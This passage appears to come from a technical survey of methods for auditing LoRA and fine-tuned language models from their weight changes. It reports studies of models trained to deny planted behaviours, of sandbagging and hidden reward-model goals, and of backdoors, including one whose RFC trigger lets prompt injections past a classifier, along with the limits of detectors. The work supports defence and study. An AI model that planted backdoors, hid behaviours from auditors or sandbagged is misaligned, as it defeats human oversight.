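The size of the dataset also affects the weight update. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on sets of different sizes, keeping the other settings fixed. Smaller sets produced larger weight updates, probably because the model overfits faster when it has fewer images.

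DSiRe estimates the size of the fine-tuning dataset from the singular values of each matrix's weight update, which measure how strong the update is in each of its r independent directions. The auditor first trains reference adapters on datasets of known size. For each layer of the unknown adapter, the auditor then finds the reference with the most similar singular values, and takes the most common dataset size among these matches as the estimate.

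| Possible numbers of images | Correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69.3% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86.1% | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 91.9% | 41.8 images |

The method only chooses among the listed sizes, which makes the last two rows easier than they look. Changing the rank between 8 and 64 had little effect. Randomly flipping the training images, a common way to add variety, reduced accuracy on the middle row from 86.1% to 59.7%. In a 2025 workshop version, *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, Salama and colleagues report that the method also works for other types of data and other ways of fine-tuning.

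Putterman and colleagues found that an adapter's singular values predict how many image classes it was trained on better than they predict which classes those were. A network given only the singular values predicted the number of classes correctly in 73.1% of cases and identified the classes with 65.6% accuracy. This makes sense because singular values measure the strength of an update but not its direction.

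Dataset size is hard to infer from the size of the example adapter's update, mainly because a higher learning rate or more steps would also produce a larger update, and the auditor usually knows neither. The relationship between dataset size and update size might even reverse. Salama and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps, whereas developers often train for a fixed number of epochs. At three epochs, 10,000 examples take 1,875 steps and 1,000 take only about 188, so the larger dataset could easily produce the larger update.

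## What can auditors read about the behaviour that was taught?

An auditor who cannot recover the training text may still be able to find out what the model learned from it. The singular vectors of ΔW can give clues to the text's content, though DSiRe uses only the singular values.

### The strongest directions in the weight update

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight update as a sum of simple pieces:

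ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and pushes the layer's output along one direction, u. The singular value σ is the strength of the push, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. A rank-16 update has at most 16 pieces.

Take an update with the rows (3, −0.8) and (4, 0.6). Its SVD is

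5 × (0.6, 0.8)(1, 0)ᵀ + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6)(0, 1)ᵀ

The fine-tune changes the output for the input (1, 0) by (3, 4), which has length 5 and points along (0.6, 0.8). It changes the output for the input (0, 1) by (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The fine-tune therefore mostly pushes outputs along (0.6, 0.8).

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the idea that the strongest output directions correspond to the behaviours a fine-tune has added. In every layer, they take the top 20 directions from each of two matrices, the last in the attention block and the last in the feed-forward block. Both matrices write directly into the vector that the next layer receives. A model with 32 layers gives 1,280 directions.

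The auditor then monitors these directions while the model handles ordinary conversations. For each direction, a program records the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's vector (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). If a later input produces a similarity outside this range, the program flags the input and widens the range.

The false alarm rate falls as the program processes more traffic. Among n harmless inputs from the same source, the last has a 1/n chance of being the highest on each direction and the same chance of being the lowest, so with t directions the rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

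Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger.

| How the model learned the backdoor | Attack | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four attacks | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | Multi-trigger attack | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two attacks | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Multi-trigger attack | 93.3% | 0.60% |
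| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | One attack | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary reports 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan blame that result on the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. Different trigger words gave a much better result.

They also tested models that developers had trained to forget a topic. The program flagged 91.0% of conversations about Harry Potter on one such model and 95.4% of those about harmful content on another, but only 36.2% on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking.

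This kind of alarm goes off only when somebody uses the trigger. To audit models before release, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten conversations at each end of every direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emojis, compared with one or two for the other models. Qwen did use emojis in half of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo 7B and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

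This audit can find only behaviours that occur in the million conversations, so it would miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger. The example adapter would need a different version of the method, because it changes neither of the two matrices. The auditor could follow the value matrix's update through the frozen attention output matrix, but the paper doesn't test this.

### AuditBench and the format of the training data

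AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether auditors can discover a behaviour without knowing what to look for. It has 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. For each behaviour, some models were trained on synthetic documents that describe it and others on transcripts of conversations that demonstrate it. Every model was then trained, in one of two ways, not to admit the behaviour, which makes four models per behaviour. All of them use LoRA.

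In the usual test, an investigator agent (a language model with access to the suspect model and perhaps extra tools) makes ten guesses about the behaviour that was taught, and succeeds if any of them is right.

In 2026, researchers tried a very simple use of SVD on AuditBench. Most of the weight updates have one dominant direction, and the researchers suspected that it held the planted behaviour while weaker directions held the training to deny it. They therefore kept only the strongest direction in each matrix's update, asked the resulting model 15 questions that invited a confession, and gave the answers to GPT-5, which made the ten guesses.

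One of the models had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. With its full adapter, it gave the bland answer that it sometimes hedges too much, but with the reduced adapter it described a tendency to be too agreeable with people who mention certain employers or credentials.

The method succeeded on 85–98% of attempts for models trained on documents but only 18–38% for those trained on transcripts, which is no better than ordinary questioning of the unmodified models (about 40%).

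The theory about separate directions is unproven, and there may be a simpler reason for the gap. Before the denial training, the document models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript models 10.5%. Removing that training can't produce a confession the model would not have made without it. The documents describe the behaviour, so a model trained on them learns to write such descriptions, whereas a model trained on transcripts has to work out the description from its own conduct.

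Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *From LoRA to Language*, which studies "skill documents". These are instructions for a type of task, which developers sometimes convert into LoRA adapters to keep prompts short. The researchers trained a small second adapter to make the adapted model write out the document. This recovered 39–44% of the key instructions in unseen documents when the skill adapter's training had stored the text, but only 1–2% when the skill adapter had learned only from answers shaped by the document.

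For adapters trained on behaviour alone, Swadha and colleagues did better with an agent that ran the base and adapted models on the same tasks and wrote instructions based on the differences. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, these instructions gave 58–71% of the adapter's improvement. But when the behaviour was easy to guess, an agent that learned from its scores in the game did just as well without the adapter.

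Auditors should probably expect results closer to the lower figures. Most chat fine-tunes consist of demonstrations, like the customer chats in the example adapter. A developer who wanted to hide a behaviour would have little reason to include documents describing it.

### Training a model to describe its own fine-tune

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). The auditor attaches a second LoRA adapter, the reader, to the fine-tuned model and asks the combined model a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"

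Goel and colleagues made 4,660 fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known hidden topic. They then trained a single reader to give the right answer on all of them, keeping the fine-tunes frozen. Each fine-tune brought up its topic, for example basketball, only when a message began with a certain code, such as "Your SEP code is 432".

In a second experiment, they trained each of 8,760 fine-tunes on 100 news stories about a single event, and the reader had to write a headline. The table shows average grades, on a scale of 1 to 5, for 100 unseen fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

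| Reader | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None (direct question) | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The reader is very good at the task it was trained for, but it does not work on other tasks. Within that task, it did almost as well on fine-tunes that used an invisible character as the trigger instead of a code, and a reader trained on rank-1 adapters also worked on adapters of higher rank.

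Goel and colleagues also failed to recover the triggers. When they trained a reader to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models, no better than guessing. They suggest that a model can recognise a code without being able to produce it, much as a website can check a password that it stores only in scrambled form.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more varied training data. They made 682 fine-tunes in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. Some answer maths questions correctly only when given a password, some introduce mistakes when asked to fix spelling, and some downplay fire risks. They trained the reader first on correct descriptions, then on pairs of answers to make accurate reports more likely than invented ones.

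On AuditBench, an investigator using this reader succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The SVD test also averages roughly 60%, if the ends of its two ranges are the results for the two kinds of denial training. It needed no trained reader, but its results depended much more on the format. The two tests used different questions and investigators, so they don't show which method is better.

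The reader also partly identified behaviours very unlike any in its training. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, while behaving normally in plain text. For seven of them, the reader's five most likely descriptions included the loss of refusals in at least one of five runs. It never mentioned the cipher. Like DIT, it could describe what the models had learned to do, but not the input that triggered it. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages during training. The codes that DIT missed were in the users' messages too.

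The reader found 16 of the 52 habits planted in a model. All 52 served one hidden goal, to score highly with a reward model (a model that grades answers during training), but the reader never reported that goal.

False reports are a bigger problem for an auditor. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the reader to models with no planted behaviour, it tended to report one from its own training set. They also tried it on two models that sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than they can. It mentioned sandbagging in 33.0% of answers for these models, but also in 15.8% of answers for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. An auditor who thought there was a 10% chance of sandbagging should therefore raise it to only about 19% after one answer that mentions it.

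### Reading the weights as input

The readers described above work inside the fine-tuned model. A LoRAcle is a separate language model that receives the weight update as part of its prompt, without ever running the fine-tuned model.

*LoRAcles* (2026) trains many adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trains the reader to answer questions about those documents. This training data is easy to produce because nobody has to invent or demonstrate behaviours, so the method scales to 100,000 adapters. Performance improved steadily up to that number.

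One version, *LoRAcle*, reads fine-tunes of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, and its model card describes how the weights get into the prompt. A program computes the 16 strongest directions for each of seven types of matrix in each of 48 layers, which makes 5,376 vectors. It scales every vector to the same relative size, then adds them to the reader's own token vectors at placeholder positions near the start of the prompt. Because of the scaling, the reader gets information about which directions are strongest but not by how much.

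The developers trained this reader on about 13,400 adapters and tested it on 181 others by measuring its perplexity on the correct answers, where lower is better. Perplexity was 6.0 with the right adapter's vectors, 12.1 with random vectors and 14.6 with vectors from a different adapter. The reader therefore uses the weights, since its predictions were worse with another adapter's vectors than with random ones.

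Other readers can fail this check even when their scores look reasonable. Swadha and colleagues also trained readers that take an adapter's weights as input, and the better one recovered 22.7% of the key instructions. It still scored 22.5% when given a different skill's adapter, because it had learned to write plausible skill documents and made almost no use of the weights.

*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench and the first meaningful success at describing semantic triggers, which depend on the meaning of a prompt instead of an exact string. This is progress on DIT's zero out of 100, but the task is different because a language model can put a concept such as "questions about elections" into words more readily than a random code.

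The paper reports that the readers often hallucinate and find only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. According to the model card, the reader reliably identifies the subject and tone but may attach the wrong name to a fact, so an auditor can't treat its output as recovered text. The adapters in its training set were also trained for only 16 steps each, compared with 1,875 for the example adapter.

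### Averaging fine-tunes to get more training data

*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that a reader trained on few fine-tunes soon memorises them. With 520 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, the reader's training loss fell almost to zero within 300 steps, and its results on AuditBench then got slightly worse.

They make new fine-tunes by averaging the weights of existing ones. If one model mentions tidal pools in every answer and another always picks the cheapest house, a weighted average of the two usually does some of both. A language model merges the two descriptions, and the reader trains on the averaged weights and the merged description. Making each new example takes almost no compute because nobody has to train another fine-tune.

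With three-quarters of the training examples merged, the share of answers that named the right behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 31%. The table shows approximate shares for each part of AuditBench, calculated from the gains that Boëlle and colleagues report. SFT and KTO are the two ways of training a model to deny its behaviour. SFT uses answers without confessions, and KTO uses answers marked as good or bad.

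| Format | Denial training | Ordinary reader | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | SFT | 18% | 23% |
| Transcripts | KTO | 17% | 24% |
| Documents | SFT | 19% | 23% |
| Documents | KTO | 8.2% | 8.5% |

Documents were no easier than transcripts here, and with KTO they were much harder. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that these KTO fine-tunes differ too much from the ones the reader trained on, most of which learned from demonstrations. No format is easiest for every method, so an auditor would benefit from trying several formats.

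Even with averaging, more than three-quarters of the answers failed to name the behaviour. The reader did much better on fine-tunes for ordinary language tasks such as translation, with average grades above 4 out of 5. But for every task in that test, the reader had already trained on another fine-tune for the same task, so it only had to recognise the task.

Each reader works only with the base model it was trained for. A company that fine-tunes one model hundreds of times could reuse a reader, but an auditor who receives an adapter for an unusual base model would first have to make hundreds or thousands of fine-tunes to train a reader.

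### Comparing the two models on unrelated text

Auditors can also do without a trained reader. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the base model's middle-layer activation vector from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over all the texts.

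The averages indicate the subject of the fine-tune, even though the web texts are unrelated to it. An auditor can translate them into the words they most resemble, or add them to the model's vectors while the model answers ordinary questions. In one example, a model trained on false facts about baking was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With the average difference added, it produced the title of a scientific guide to baking cakes.

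Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an investigator agent and tested it on 33 fine-tunes of seven models. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general purpose of 91% of the fine-tunes. An agent without the clues identified 39%, even with 50 questions. On specific details, which were harder to identify, the agent with the clues scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the fine-tunes, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

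Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant bias toward baking can lower the model's loss. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's values along the trace with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two of them.

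This explanation also predicts when the method will fail. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into a fine-tuning set of 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. The smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well, which explains part of its weaker trace. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

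*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recovers more from such mixed datasets. The method compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tune raised the most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A word that the fine-tune makes only slightly more likely can have one of the highest counts if this happens in thousands of places, even if the model never writes the word.

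On a Qwen model trained on the baking facts, Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than activation differences at every mixing ratio, up to two web texts per baking document. The investigator agent also received higher grades.

They also tested the model with 52 hidden habits and found tokens related to at least a third of them. "Kotlin" was fifth on the list, and one of the habits concerned that programming language. "Chocolate" was eighth, and another habit was to add chocolate to recipes. The tokens varied with the choice of text. Multilingual text produced names of colours, which matched a habit in Spanish answers, and maths problems produced "odds".

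This result may look better than it would in a real audit, because Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to habits they already knew. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to ask about the language, but not that the model avoids a certain feature of it. The list also contains common words such as "for", "in" and "to", which are less informative.

Some tokens come from the format of the training data. Kocher and colleagues used a statistical method to group tokens that tend to rise together in a model trained on both baking and programming documents. One group was about baking, another was about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. Similarly, the tokens from a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay".

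Tokens can also easily mislead an auditor into thinking the training data was harmful. Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data often made pornographic words more prominent among the tokens, possibly because the base model had learned to suppress them and the web text undid this.

### From the behaviour back to the dataset

These methods show what a model learned, which can differ from what its training data contained. Activation differences and Diff Mining both reveal one Qwen model's preference for cats, but its training data consisted only of number sequences generated by another model with that preference. An auditor who concluded from these results that the dataset was about cats would be wrong.

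The strength of a trace also doesn't reliably show how much data produced it. OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the directions they found with samples of that data. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the samples but produced no directions, while Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% and produced three.

Suppose again that 20 of the example adapter's 10,000 customer chats plant a backdoor. Over three epochs, these chats appear 60 times in total, so they affect at most 60 of the 1,875 training steps. Diff Mining would probably return the vocabulary of customer service, and a trained reader would probably describe a helpful support agent. Both descriptions would be accurate but would leave out the backdoor. The backdoor might still have a strong direction of its own, as in the models Zhong and Raghunathan tested, but an auditor would have to run the trigger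 through the model to see what the backdoor does.

None of the methods can pick out those 20 chats or any other individual example. Even DIT's news reader, which comes closest to summarising a dataset, produces one headline for 100 stories about the same event. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether something is wrong can skip the description and use a classifier that flags poisoned adapters.

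## Can a backdoor or harmful training data be detected from the update?

Backdoors are hard to detect, even when the auditor only needs to know whether one exists. A handful of training examples may be enough to plant one, and the auditor doesn't know which trigger to try, because almost any phrase could be one. Without the trigger, the model passes ordinary tests. But the backdoor is in the weights even when the trigger isn't used, so the weights may show signs of it that the model's answers don't.

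### How few examples plant a backdoor

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how many poisoned examples an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. The adapters label messages to a chatbot as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. Lelle started with 546 clean examples and added copies of some of the injections, each labelled harmless and beginning with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are numbered documents about internet standards.) If the backdoor works, anyone who knows the phrase can get an injection past the classifier.

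The table shows results for rank-16 adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The rows for 15, 19 and 23 examples are averages over three adapters, and the others come from one adapter each.

| Poisoned examples | Injections let through with the trigger | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 19 | 56.1% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

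With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked every time. Lelle says these made up 4.2% of the training data, although 25 out of 571 is about 4.4%. Accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed, so a standard test would not reveal the backdoor.

A lower rank made the backdoor weaker but did not prevent it. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters let through 52.8% of triggered injections on average, while ranks 16 and 32 let through all of them. Accuracy without the trigger was about the same at every rank. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, needed fewer poisoned examples. Ten gave an average success rate of 85%, and 15 gave 96%.

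The hypothetical backdoor in the example adapter uses 20 examples out of 10,000, or 0.2%. Twenty examples were enough on the 7B model, but they made up about 3.5% of its fine-tuning data, and training made five or six passes instead of three. Lelle used only one dataset, so the results don't show whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

An auditor may not need the exact trigger to detect a backdoor. After training on 50 poisoned examples, the 1.5B model let through 96% of injections that cited a different RFC and section, but only 17% of those that cited other standards in the same format. It had mostly learned to react to "RFC" and a number. A small Llama model trained on the same trigger reacted to any message that began with "per". Trying many plausible phrases can therefore work, but only if one contains the right word, which the auditor can't know in advance.

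### Classifiers trained on adapter weights

Several researchers have instead trained classifiers on the weights of adapters known to be clean or backdoored. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced the first such classifier, along with PADBench, a library of clean and backdoored adapters. The classifier takes the full query and value updates as input, about a billion numbers for a model like Llama 2-7B.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use only 20 numbers. They look at one layer and compute five statistics for the update to each of its four attention matrices (query, key, value and output):

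- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- concentration, which is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them
- entropy, which is high when the singular values are similar and low when a few dominate
- kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest

They expected a backdoor to raise concentration and lower entropy because it teaches a simple rule that one strong direction could store. For example, an update with singular values 3, 3, 2 and 2 has a concentration of 0.3 and an entropy of 1.37. With singular values 6, 2, 1 and 1, concentration rises to 0.6 and entropy falls to 1.09.

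A logistic regression then multiplies each of the 20 numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one such detector for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and tested it on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned ones. All three detectors classified every adapter correctly, even though poisoned examples made up only 1% to 5% of the poisoned adapters' training data.

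However, the test was easier than a real audit. The backdoors in the test set used the same two triggers as those in the training set, "cf" and "Important update:". The paper also says the adapters were applied at the layer the detector inspects. If they changed no other layer, the detector inspected the only layer that could contain the backdoor.

The most useful statistic also differed between model families: concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. An auditor checking adapters for another family would therefore need a new set of clean and backdoored examples.

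### Attacks and adapters the classifier has not seen

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors cope with unfamiliar cases. Its own detector is also a logistic regression on singular-value statistics, but it keeps more detail. Each attention layer consists of parallel parts called heads. For every head in every layer, the detector computes 16 statistics each for the query update, the value update and their sum, which gives about 49,000 numbers for Llama 2-7B.

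The table below gives each result as an AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored adapter higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Each row shows the result of testing the detector on something left out of its training set.

| Left out of training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (new adapters of familiar kinds) | 0.999 |
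| One of four attacks on a news classifier | 0.910–0.989 |
| An attack planted in general instructions (Alpaca) | 0.635 |
| One adapter rank between 8 and 2,048 | 0.960–1.000 |
| LoRA or one of three close variants | 0.992–1.000 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training | 0.263 |

The detector was hardly affected by adapters of an unfamiliar rank, but could be affected by attacks it hadn't seen. The low Alpaca score is the most relevant to the example adapter, because customer chats are more like general instructions than news classification. On AdaLoRA, the detector usually scored clean adapters higher than backdoored ones. An auditor could correct this by reversing the scores, but would first need to test the detector on known AdaLoRA backdoors.

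Pitzalis and colleagues did not train a detector on one base model and test it on another. Z-PEFT did very well on five base models, but each test used kinds of adapters the detector had seen in training.

On the four news attacks, Z-PEFT's average AUROC was 0.943, compared with 0.840 for *PEFTGuard*, which Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training after 24 hours. The method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Unfamiliarity with the attacks can't be the main reason, because the method scored only 0.41 to 0.64 on three of them even when it had trained on the same attack. But Pitzalis and colleagues used a simpler version, which combines the attention matrices and produces five numbers instead of 20, and PADBench contains only query and value updates. The low score shows that the method's perfect result doesn't carry over to this version on other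 adapters, but it leaves open how the full version would have done.

### Where to set the alarm

A high AUROC means that backdoored adapters tend to score higher than clean ones, but an auditor with a single adapter also needs a threshold for calling it backdoored. Pitzalis and colleagues set theirs using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which an auditor wouldn't know. They acknowledge that their accuracy figures therefore don't predict accuracy in practice.

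Lelle shows how fragile a threshold can be. On the 1.5B model, one statistic perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. It measures how much the size of the update varies across the adapter's 196 matrices. But the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean value, and a slightly different learning rate or number of steps could easily change the sizes by more than that.

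Four clean adapters are also too few to set a threshold. If a detector flags any adapter whose value is above the highest of the four, a fifth clean adapter trained the same way has a one-in-five chance of being flagged, because each of the five is equally likely to have the highest value.

The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the configuration file and use a separate threshold for each. But on the 7B model, the statistic's AUROC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. At that size, the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

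On the small Llama model, the same statistic scored 0.56, but four others separated the adapters perfectly. This is weak evidence, because Lelle had only six Llama adapters and could choose among 19 statistics. With six adapters, even a meaningless statistic has at least a one-in-ten chance of separating the two groups perfectly in one direction or the other.

These results also conflict with the idea that a backdoor occupies a few strong directions. On the 1.5B model, Lelle's measures of concentration scored close to chance. One possible reason is the backdoor's location. When Lelle replaced the output of the last feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers with that of a clean adapter, the trigger's success rate fell from 73% to as little as 3%. Doing the same with the value matrix never lowered it below 47%. A detector that inspects only attention matrices could miss such a backdoor.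 The example adapter changes only attention matrices, so any backdoor in it would have to be in those matrices.

### Turning the weight change into one page of text

Classifiers can flag an adapter but don't identify what is wrong with it, and training them requires many backdoored adapters. Bulut tried to avoid both problems by having a language model read a summary of the weight change. The language model also gets a description of what the fine-tune is supposed to do, because a team may have asked for a change that would otherwise look like an attack.

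Bulut fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 270M to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase makes the model send requests to the wrong domain, such as billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. A script summarises the weight update ΔW in two 40-row tables without running any text through the model.

The first table uses the strongest output directions of the weight update, as Zhong and Raghunathan do, as well as the individual neurons that changed most. A language model picks its next token by comparing its final internal vector with a stored vector for each token. The script compares each direction with the same stored vectors and lists the tokens that match best. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so this table shows that the fine-tune affected a token but not whether it made the token more likely.

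The second table covers the feed-forward block of the last layer. The script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks and feeds each token's vector through this block twice, with the old weights and with the new ones. For each of these tokens, it lists the five tokens whose scores rose the most. In the row for "test" on one backdoored model's page, "invalid" rose the most. None of 22 clean fine-tunes that Bulut made for comparison had "invalid" in the top five for "test". A reader who knows that the hostnames end in "test" can work out the redirect from this row.

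GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, read each page with the brief and the six tasks and estimated the probability of a security-relevant change the brief didn't cover. Bulut counted an update as flagged if this probability was above 50%. The table covers full fine-tunes and leaves out models that failed to learn their backdoor.

| Update | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid (main backdoor) | 40 of 47 |
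| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the hostname changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |

The reader also described the redirect correctly for all 40 flagged models with the main backdoor. It flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the redirect. The verdicts therefore depended on the rows that showed the redirect and on the purpose of the fine-tune.

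However, Bulut designed the page around this kind of redirect, and the results for other backdoors are much weaker. The language model may not add much. A simple script that looked for new words in hostnames also flagged 40 of the 47 models from the same pages, although it raised 26 false alarms, compared with the language model's seven. Over a wider set of tests, the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

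Even a 2.2% false alarm rate can be too high if backdoors are rare. If ten of 1,000 fine-tunes had the main backdoor, the reader would flag about nine of them and 22 clean ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

The detection rate also fell as the share of poisoned examples fell, from 15 of 16 at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%. Bulut didn't test shares below 4%, which is 20 times the example adapter's 0.2%.

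### Why the reader missed every adapter

Bulut also tested 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, and the reader flagged none of them from the weight summary. Some of these, like the example adapter, were rank 16 and changed only the query and value matrices.

It did much better with a page made by running the models. For this page, the base and fine-tuned models each process the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely in three or more tasks. None of the tasks contains the trigger, but the method still works because the poisoned training also made the wrong domain more likely in ordinary requests.

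| Updates | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after running the models |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The zero in the table is consistent with the perfect scores of the adapter classifiers because the two methods do different tasks. The classifiers learn a statistical pattern from labelled backdoors and only have to recognise it again, whereas Bulut's reader had to infer the hidden behaviour from a list of words, with no backdoored examples to learn from. The page also left out the size of the update, which the classifiers use.

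The adapters also changed only attention matrices, so the feed-forward block used for the second table was identical in both models, and the table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only seven of the 48 backdoored adapters. The adapters' weights may well contain enough evidence of the backdoor, but the tables showed very little of it.

Running the models is therefore the better choice for an adapter like the example. It takes only 12 passes, two for each of the six tasks. But it would probably miss a backdoor that affects only tasks unlike those six, or one that has no visible effect without its trigger.

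These detectors are mostly untested against an attacker who knows how they work, although *PEFTGuard* reports robustness to several such attacks.

### The trace of openly harmful training

Harmful training data don't always come with a trigger. A developer can simply train a model to answer dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, found that the weight update shows how large a part such examples played in training. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.)

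Their method, TRACE, starts with reference fine-tunes of the same base model. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. Averaging the updates of the first group gives a harmful reference, H. The refusal and harmless groups count equally toward a non-harmful reference, N. The auditor then finds the non-negative numbers a and b that bring a × H + b × N as close as possible to the unknown update:

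ΔW ≈ a × H + b × N

score = a / (a + b)

For example, suppose H is (4, 1), N is (1, 3) and the unknown update is (1.75, 2.5). One quarter of H plus three quarters of N equals this update, so the score is 0.25. In practice, the score rises with the share of harmful examples but isn't an estimate of that share.

Bao and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless examples in 19 proportions, from 0% to 100% harmful. They trained ten LoRA adapters at each proportion for each of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, 760 in total. For each model, the rank correlation between the scores and the harmful shares was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly.

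A high score might mean only that the training data mentioned dangerous subjects. To test this, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on the same prompts in the same order, with the same random seed. One adapter in each pair learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other learned to refuse them. As the share of harmful prompts grew, the scores rose for compliance but generally fell for refusal. The score therefore depends on how the model learned to respond to the prompts.

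Further tests checked whether other factors could explain the scores. The share of harmful examples explained 92% to 97% of the variation in scores, while their number explained 61% to 76%. Longer training made the updates larger but did not consistently raise the scores of harmless fine-tunes. The correlation stayed above 0.95 after the researchers accounted for prompt and answer length.

The next table shows how well the score separates harmful adapters from the two kinds of harmless ones, as an AUROC averaged over the four models.

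| Share of harmful requests | Compliance versus harmless tasks | Compliance versus refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
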